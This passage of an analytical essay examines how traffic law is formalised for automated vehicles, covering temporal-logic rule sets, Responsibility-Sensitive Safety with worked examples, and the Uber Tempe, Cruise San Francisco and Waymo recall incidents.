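Failing to brake in the cut-in case seems to violate Section 1(2) of the StVO, the duty to harm or endanger no one. If a driver sees a slower car pull out 10 metres ahead, has room to brake and does nothing, that driver is endangering the car's occupants. The driver also could not rely on the German principle of trust, since the other driver's mistake is plainly visible.

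Maierhofer and colleagues cite section 1(2), the duty not to endanger, obstruct or inconvenience others, only as a source for two rules: R_G4, which prohibits dawdling, and R_I5, which concerns making room for merging traffic. Both are reasonable derivations, but the rest of the duty has no formula. German law therefore covers the example, and the nine rules miss it because that part of the duty was not translated into temporal logic.

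This matters for what a manufacturer can claim about liability. Rizaldi and colleagues reasoned that automated vehicles that always comply with traffic rules should not be held liable for any accident. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) write, a little more cautiously, that operators can fully control compliance unless other road users breach the rules, and that responsible operators can therefore avoid liability claims. The driver who pulled out did breach a rule, since Esterle and colleagues, for one, require a safe gap to the vehicle behind at every lane change. But *Jackson v Murray* shows that another person's fault need not clear a driver who had time to respond. A manufacturer that checked its car only against the nine formulas would have no evidence that the car responds at all.

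### What the formal rule sets leave out

The cut-in is a gap inside a rule, but the published rule sets also leave out some situations deliberately. Esterle and colleagues exclude pedestrians, cyclists, limited visibility, breakdowns, parking, towing, indicator signals and the clearing of accidents. The Munich motorway rules do address visibility, since R_G3 requires a car to be able to stop within its field of view. However, R_G1 applies only to vehicles. At 30 m/s, it requires the automated car to stay 54 metres behind a broken-down car in the lane, but it doesn't cover a ladder in the lane or a driver who has got out of the broken-down car.

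Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, added five junction rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They exclude pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses and rail vehicles, and assume that the automated car has an unobstructed view. They give limited space as the reason and leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work. None of the three rule sets yet covers the child who steps out from between parked cars or the girl whom the doctor in *FLR v Chandran* hit on a crossing.

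The 2022 rules do make one advance, because they turn part of the general duty into something measurable. Drawing on section 1(2), among other sources, the authors define what it means not to endanger another vehicle at a junction. Take the area where the two vehicles' paths overlap:

- The automated car must have left this area at least one second before the other vehicle enters it.
- If the other vehicle goes first, the automated car must wait half a second after it has left.
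- The automated car must not make the other vehicle brake. The test is whether the other vehicle slows by 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres of it.

Lawyers could argue about each of these numbers, but a checker can use them. However, the condition appears only in the three rules that require the automated car to give way. The five rules place no corresponding duty on a car with priority, although the StVO does. If another driver runs a stop sign and pulls across its path, the automated car can drive straight into the side of that vehicle without breaking any of the five rules.

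Later researchers have mostly used these rules without changing them. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) still cites both the 2020 and the 2022 sets. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses R_G1 with the three-second exception unchanged.

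### A shorter exception

The three-second exception could be shortened, but it would have to end before 1.25 seconds to rule out the collision in the example. The automated car would need to regain its full safe distance by then. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the hardest possible braking, it does so at 1.23 seconds, so an exception of 1.24 seconds would just work. But it would require an emergency stop where much gentler braking would have been enough, and the driver behind might not be able to brake as hard.

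No length of exception works for a closer cut-in. If the other car pulls out only 6 metres ahead, the cars would collide after 0.75 seconds. The automated car can avoid the collision by braking at about 9 m/s², but it cannot restore the safe distance before about 1.4 seconds. Any exception short enough to count that collision as a violation would make the automated car a violator whatever it does, which the exception is meant to prevent.

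### A formula against collisions

Another repair is to add the missing rule:

$$G\,(\neg\,\text{collide}(x_{ego}))$$

Esterle and colleagues define a collision predicate, which is true when a vehicle hits a road boundary, an obstacle or another road user, but none of their six formalised rules uses it. A formula using this predicate would cover the cut-in, the ladder and the driver who ran the stop sign. It can also serve as a training reward.

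The formula would also cover many collisions that are not the automated car's fault. A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light would violate it. Engineers could limit the formula to collisions that the car could have avoided, but then they would have to say what the car should have done, which again requires defining reasonable care.

The formula also gives a planner little help in advance, because the planner has to predict where other road users will be, and an inaccurate prediction can leave a collision in its trajectory. Lin and colleagues base their predictions on each vehicle's most likely behaviour. Their system monitors the planned trajectory and, if it breaks a traffic rule, keeps the early part and recomputes the rest. Collision avoidance is a default requirement for the recomputed part, and they assume that the early part is already free of collisions.

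In the cut-in example, the plan to continue at 30 m/s breaks no rule, so this system would find nothing to repair. The original planner would have to prevent the crash. Planners normally check for collisions, so a real car with this software might well brake. But that check is outside the rule set, so a certificate of rule compliance would not show whether it works.

A no-collision rule will sometimes conflict with the others, so someone has to rank them. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane, which a car can pass only by crossing the lane boundary. Their planner first compares how badly each possible trajectory violates the top-ranked requirement, which in their example is collision avoidance, and considers the next requirement only to break a tie.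 Such a ranking would resolve the conflict with R_G4 in the cut-in example, because driving slowly for a short time could never outweigh a crash.

Optimising against a strict ranking of rules is usually slow to compute. Halder and colleagues speed it up by rounding the violations into discrete levels and combining them into a single number. The usual alternative, a weighted sum, needs weights that depend heavily on the scenario and are difficult to tune. Apart from the effect of rounding, a strict ranking also allows any breach of a lower rule to avoid even a light scrape. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the scrape is and what the breach might lead to, which the ranking does not include.

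### A duty to brake

The narrowest repair would keep the three seconds and fill them with a duty. While the gap is too short after a cut-in, and the car ahead is slower, the automated car would have to brake at a rate of at least

$$a_{req}=\frac{(v_{ego}-v_o)^2}{2g}$$

where g is the gap. In the example this comes to 4.2 m/s² once the car has reacted. If the other car pulls in at a higher speed and draws away, the automated car need not brake at all. Unlike a shorter exception, this would not punish the automated car for failing to restore a distance that someone else took away.

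European regulators drafted something similar. According to *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), the draft required an ADS to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment was at least

$$\frac{v_r-v_f}{2a}+\frac{\tau}{2}+\tau_{reaction}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the cars behind and in front, a is the braking rate, and τ can be read as the time the brakes need to reach full force. With the Munich group's figures and a τ of 0.6 seconds, the threshold in the example is 1.0 second. When the other car first touches the line, 1.25 seconds remain, so the automated car would have to avoid the other car.

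However, the draft counted the time remaining only from when the other vehicle was more than 30 centimetres into the lane. By then 0.95 seconds remain, and the duty no longer applies. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that an ADS could recognise a cut-in much earlier and avoid far more of these collisions. It adds that when a vehicle cuts in very close, braking may not be enough and the ADS has to steer away, which a duty to brake would not require.

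A duty of this kind also covers only the situation its drafters had in mind. The car that runs a stop sign and the ladder would each need another clause. Halder and colleagues consider writing out every combination of conflicting requirements in advance to be often intractable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that the company Mobileye published in 2017, avoids some of this work by prescribing a response whenever the distance to another road user becomes dangerous, regardless of who caused the danger.

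## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the duty of care written as formulas

In the motorway cut-in, the automated car could hit a slower vehicle without breaking any of the nine formalised rules, because the general duty not to endanger others had no formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at Mobileye, Intel's self-driving division, tried to supply one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that traffic law is well defined except for the duty of care. What counts as careful depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts clarify case by case, after accidents. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about how badly other people might behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns those assumptions into numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, and uses them to calculate what a careful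 driver must do.

### Giving up absolute safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway has no such action, because it can neither stop them from swerving into it nor move out of the way. Absolute safety would require staying off the road. They therefore require only that the car never cause an accident and that it be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

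Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rejected demonstrating safety by driving a great many miles. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that statistically would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. A proof about how the car makes decisions would avoid this, provided the car's sensors are reliable.

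RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. When moving into another lane, leave the drivers there room to respond.
3. Having priority does not entitle a driver to force a way through.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Unlike the Munich group's junction rules, Rule 3 puts a duty on drivers with priority. If a car is stuck in the junction when the light turns green for the cross traffic, an approaching driver must brake if there is room to do so.

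### The safe distance and the proper response

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_max,accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
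- a_min,brake is the least it must brake afterwards.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The motorway rule R_G1 compares stopping distances similarly, but RSS also allows for a rear car that is accelerating when the front car starts to brake.

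Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The required gap is

$$20+1+\frac{22^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=20+1+60.5-25=56.5\text{ metres}$$

When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is "dangerous" and both drivers must make a proper response. During the response time, the rear driver may accelerate at no more than a_max,accel. The rear driver must then brake at a_min,brake or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front driver must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

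The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the rear car to stop in time if it carries out the proper response, even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. So no collision happens before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, and the argument then repeats.

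Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone complies, a result they call "utopia". Each car applies the rules to every other road user separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the amount of computation low.

### A front car that stops dead

Now suppose that the front car hits a boulder and stops almost instantly, with the follower exactly 56.5 metres behind. During its response time, the follower accelerates as the model allows, covering 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It has 35.5 metres left. If it brakes at the prescribed 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at

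$$\sqrt{22^2-2\times4\times35.5}\approx14\text{ m/s}$$

or about 51 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it needs just over 30 metres and stops with 5 metres to spare.

The proof still holds, because the lead car slowed down faster than the model assumes it can. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a joint project with Intel, lists a lead car hitting a fallen boulder among the events that violate RSS's assumptions. But a follower that brakes at 4 m/s² meets every requirement of the basic proper response and still hits the lead car at the speed of town traffic, even though it could have stopped in time.

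### The duty to avoid a crash

Rule 5 is meant to cover such cases. In the formal version, a driver must carry out an evasive manoeuvre if another driver has failed to respond properly and a legal manoeuvre is available. To qualify, the manoeuvre must avoid the collision and end at a safe distance, assuming the other car carries on as it is. It may not involve braking harder than a_max,brake, and it must respect the driver's duties towards everyone else, so that it does not cause a second crash.

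Braking at 8 m/s² behind the stopped car qualifies. The follower stops about 5 metres away, and the formula requires only 1.5 metres between two stationary cars. A third car that keeps its own RSS distance behind the follower also has room to stop, because that distance allows for the follower braking at up to 8 m/s².

The cut-in on the motorway also depends on rule 5. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the basic response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Before the slower car pulled out, it was already too close lengthways, which is harmless in separate lanes. The sideways gap became unsafe last, so the basic response is sideways. The driver pulling out must stop moving across, and the automated car must not drift towards the other car. An automated car that continues straight ahead at 30 m/s complies with this, so only rule 5 requires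 it to brake.

However, the formal version of rule 5 applies only if the driver can avoid the collision. Suppose regulators raised the rear car's minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s² because automated cars brake well. The required gap would fall to about 36 metres. If the front car stopped instantly, a follower braking at 8 m/s² would now hit it at about 15 m/s. With no room to swerve, the follower could not avoid the crash, so rule 5 would not apply. It could brake at only 6 m/s², hit the car at about 17 m/s and still comply, although a sensible engineer would make it brake as hard as it could.

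A similar problem arises when the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary one. For a follower 56.5 metres back, this is almost the same as the car ahead stopping instantly, except that the follower has one extra car length to brake in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the follower must swerve too if it can. Read literally, though, their definition does not impose this duty, because it applies only if the other car in the pair has failed to respond properly, and the stationary car has done nothing wrong.

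If the follower cannot avoid the stationary car, nobody is clearly responsible under RSS. The follower was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from anything in front, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring followers to allow for a hidden stationary car, but decided that this would make normal motorway driving impossible. In the example, the requirement would raise the minimum gap from 56.5 to 81.5 metres.

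### Why rule 5 is hard to formalise

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, explain why ordinary temporal logic is poorly suited to expressing duties. In temporal logic, whatever is necessarily true is true. If "necessarily no collision" expressed a duty, a collision would contradict the statement, though in reality a driver may simply have broken the duty. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, avoids this problem. The version they use distinguishes what a car will do, what it can do, what it sees to and what it ought to do.

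Formalizing even rule 1 required a choice between two duties. One could write that the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead, or that it ought to refrain from deliberately bringing about such a collision. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), *Algorithmic Ethics*, the first duty lapses once a collision is inevitable, while the second remains but is trivially satisfied.

Rule 5 combines ability ("if you can"), causation ("without causing another") and obligation in one sentence. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left it out of both papers, along with rule 4 on visibility, as "too vague for formalization". Mobileye's definitions do formalize it, but only by adding details the sentence doesn't specify, including a prediction of what the other car will do and a limit on how hard to brake.

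Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated part of RSS into signal temporal logic. They list only four rules, without rule 5, and encode the two on following distance and sideways distance. Their formula for following has the form

$$G\big((\text{safe}\wedge\bigcirc\neg\text{safe})\Rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{response}\big)$$

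where ○ means "at the next sample". Whenever the gap changes from safe to unsafe, the proper response must begin. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the encoding on recorded motorway traffic and found that human drivers did not often violate RSS, assuming fast reactions. But in the pair of cars they examined closely, the gap was unsafe nearly all the time, and the formula was triggered only twice, after brief spells in which the gap was safe. A low count of violations therefore does not show that drivers kept their distance.

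They also suggest using the formula's robustness to train a driving system, with a penalty when it is negative. In the stopped-dead example, this would teach the follower nothing. The "response" part covers both cars, so the front car violates the formula as soon as the recording shows it hitting the boulder. The follower receives the same score whether it brakes at 4 m/s² and crashes or at 8 m/s² and stops. Scoring each car separately would fix this, but a follower that brakes at 4 m/s² would still count as compliant.

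### Parameters decide the result

The required gap depends heavily on the chosen figures. With the Munich group's braking rates and reaction time, their formula requires only 7 metres between two cars at 20 m/s, compared with 56.5 metres in the example above. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated RSS distances ranging from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent grip behind one that can barely slow down, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface.

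Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for the front car's braking makes the assumptions more likely to hold but also makes the car behind very defensive. They want regulators to choose the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that whoever sets the values, rather than the proof, determines how careful a driver must be.

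Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own worst case. The safety proof then holds within a region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right one. They apply the same idea to children behind parked cars. If a car treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would never move. They suggest that the car start with a low estimate of this risk at night, raise it when children are nearby, and slow right down when a ball rolls into the street. This is sensible, but it requires the car to estimate risk, which the formulas had seemed to make unnecessary.

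Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. Like the Munich group's, it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and it relies on the front vehicle being able to brake harder than the one behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, which brakes at 8 m/s², is behind a lorry travelling at 10 m/s, which can brake at only 2 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula requires 31.25 metres between them, but the car closes by 33.3 metres before their speeds match. The researchers added a correction for such cases.

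### Sensing is uncertain

The formula also needs accurate distances and speeds. Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad measurements is always possible, and that a car may not have time to take enough extra readings to make that risk negligible. The car also cannot know exactly how much grip its tyres will have over the next 50 metres.

Mobileye's answer is to detect each object with at least two independent sensing systems. A later paper on driver assistance, *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), accepts that crashes will still result from faulty hardware, software bugs and missed objects. It estimates that such failures would affect fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations. A driver-assistance system with that failure rate would still prevent most crashes by human drivers, but the paper calls an accident in every hundredth dangerous situation "a very bad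 result" for a self-driving car.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) offers a different defence, arguing that a sensing error should count as a failure only if it affects the car's ability to comply with the safety model. This helps engineers ignore harmless errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate for a car far away in another lane. But if the model requires no response to a hazard, failing to see that hazard would not count as a failure.

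### Blame is not harm

RSS holds a driver responsible for an accident if they did not carry out the proper response. Avoiding blame in this sense overlaps with avoiding harm, but without rule 5 the two can differ greatly, as the stopped-dead example shows.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raise a related objection to checking each pair of road users separately. A driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car hits the second. The first driver was not in the collision and may have obeyed every RSS limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, in their logic, failing to refrain from facilitating an accident is equivalent to bringing it about, and conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others.

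Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this design because a car's duties could conflict if it had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind and slow down for someone braking in front. It would also have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together. And if everyone had complied with RSS, the third car would have been able to stop. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it depends on everyone complying, and people don't drive that way.

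The model also assigns blame differently from some courts. In one of Mobileye's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under the model. In *FLR v Chandran*, on very similar facts, the judge held the driver mainly responsible. The model is meant to match how people interpret the law, but in this example it does not match how a British court did.

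RSS could accommodate the judge's view, because its assumptions about hidden road users can vary by location. *Vision Zero* suggests using crowd-sourced maps to identify school zones automatically. For a child hidden behind a parked car, the model assumes a maximum speed at which she might enter the road. If that speed is close to zero, a car can pass at 50 km/h, but if it is running speed, the car must slow down a great deal. The formula does not determine which maximum is reasonable for a given street.

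### Extensions and IEEE 2846

Later researchers have made RSS more flexible. *Vision Zero* generalises the safe distance to other braking patterns, so that a driver-assistance system can brake gently and early instead of hard and late. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes an extension that accepts swerving, as well as braking, as a proper response, which allows cars to drive closer together. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adapts RSS to cars that offload some of their computing over a wireless link. A car may offload computing only if the situation remains safe with the longer response time. In the paper's worked example, an extra half-second would raise the required gap from 56.5 to 73 metres.

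Other researchers use parts of RSS without its account of blame. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use its safe distance only to identify dangerous moments in driving data. Their scenarios come from an international standard for testing automated vehicles and include a car that swerves and reveals a slower one, the situation in which nobody is clearly responsible under RSS. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as a secondary check on whether a vehicle could have avoided a crash. Its main check is a simulated human driver, called a reference driver model, which brakes gradually instead of switching abruptly between safe and unsafe.

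IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. It does not prescribe RSS or any other model. By then, Jack Weast of Intel had chaired the standard's working group for more than two years, according to IEEE (2022). According to IEEE's *WG* page, a companion document from 2024 covers how to find values for the assumptions, and neither document guarantees that a vehicle is safe. The standard does not cover errors in perceiving other road users or predicting what they will do.

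## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: hazards the rules did not describe

Errors in perception and prediction, which IEEE 2846 leaves out, contributed to two crashes involving automated cars that were travelling below the speed limit. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street. The crashes illustrate what can happen when engineers design a car around the behaviour they expect. They are poor evidence of how well current cars detect pedestrians, because both systems are from past generations of the technology and are no longer in use.

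### A pedestrian where the software expected none

The main account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Shortly before 10 pm, the car, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator behind the wheel, was heading north at just under the 45 mph speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation on the car's left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Decorative brickwork in the reservation looked like a path, although signs there told pedestrians not to cross. Arizona law required her to give way to vehicles, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgment.

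The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
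| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and the usual goal of that type of object. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking across the road the whole time.

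Uber's automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber's engineers had included that goal only for pedestrians near crosswalks. It might still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously.

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it did not prepare its software for pedestrians who broke the rule.

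Because of this assumption, the car lost several seconds in which it could have braked. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the point of collision. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 2.7 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop.

Under Arizona's statutes, as in the judgment in *Upson*, drivers may not rely on other people's care. The statutes give vehicles priority over pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but also require drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". Herzberg broke a specific rule by crossing where she did, but the car's speed and lane position did not break any, so only the general duty of care required it to slow down for her.

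### The second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

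After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably made less difference than the limits on braking. The speeds recorded by the NTSB imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. If it had begun braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because the braking force could not build up fast enough. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

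The operator, who was supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency, was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again a second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

Arizona forbids drivers to watch video, so the operator may well have broken a specific rule, and obeying it would probably have saved Herzberg's life. However, the NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and blamed Uber for not managing this risk. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed its video recordings of operators.

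Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but they suggest that the Volvo's standard system might have done better than the experimental one that replaced it.

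### A collision in the next lane

Most of the evidence on the San Francisco crash comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline and is more critical of the car's design.

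On the evening of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both cars set off towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, and she tumbled over its bonnet and roof into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

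The robotaxi may have broken a rule before any of this. While the woman was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action "as necessary" for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with this provision. Its wording leaves room for argument, which makes it closer to a general duty clause than to a speed limit, but nobody has shown that the robotaxi fully complied with it. At a lower speed, the robotaxi would also have been further back when the woman landed.

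After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second, lost track of her, and then sped up slightly. Nearly two seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either of them might get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. None of the rule sets discussed so far requires a driver to slow down because of a collision in the next lane.

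Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent also concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before she landed.

In Exponent's view, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the review compares the robotaxi with a human driver in some places and with an immature robot in others. The objection is fair, since companies promote automated cars partly for their fast reactions.

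### Pulling over with a person underneath

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made one of the wheels slip, and the software treated the slip as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

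This manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car should not continue its journey. Clearing the lane is normally sensible because other vehicles may hit a car stopped in a live lane or swerve to avoid it, and the stopped car can block an ambulance. Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, so it had a particular reason to clear lanes quickly.

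The same manoeuvre is extremely dangerous when a person is under the car. Moving was bound to injure her further, whereas staying stopped would at worst have blocked a lane until help arrived.

Cruise's software chose its response partly according to which side of the car had been hit. It should have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but it misjudged the woman's position and recorded a side impact, so it pulled over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map also mislabelled the lane's edge. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

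The robotaxi could have avoided the dragging even without detecting that she was underneath. Cruise had designed the software to treat any unidentified object that the car hit as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. That was reason to assume that the car had hit a person, and the software had no reliable information about where that person was. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging altogether.

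Weighing burden against risk, as in the minibus example, also supports waiting. Even if there were only a 1 in 100 chance that someone was under the car, waiting would be justified if dragging them were more than a hundred times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, and it is surely much worse than that.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and updated the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*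 (2024).

Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Recalls at Waymo

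Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has recalled its software several times because of hazards that its cars handled badly. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. As in Tempe, the software had detected the object but wrongly predicted that it would move in a more usual way. Waymo issued a recall in February 2024.

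In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after a series of minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss, and obeying speed limits and priority rules does not help a car detect it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

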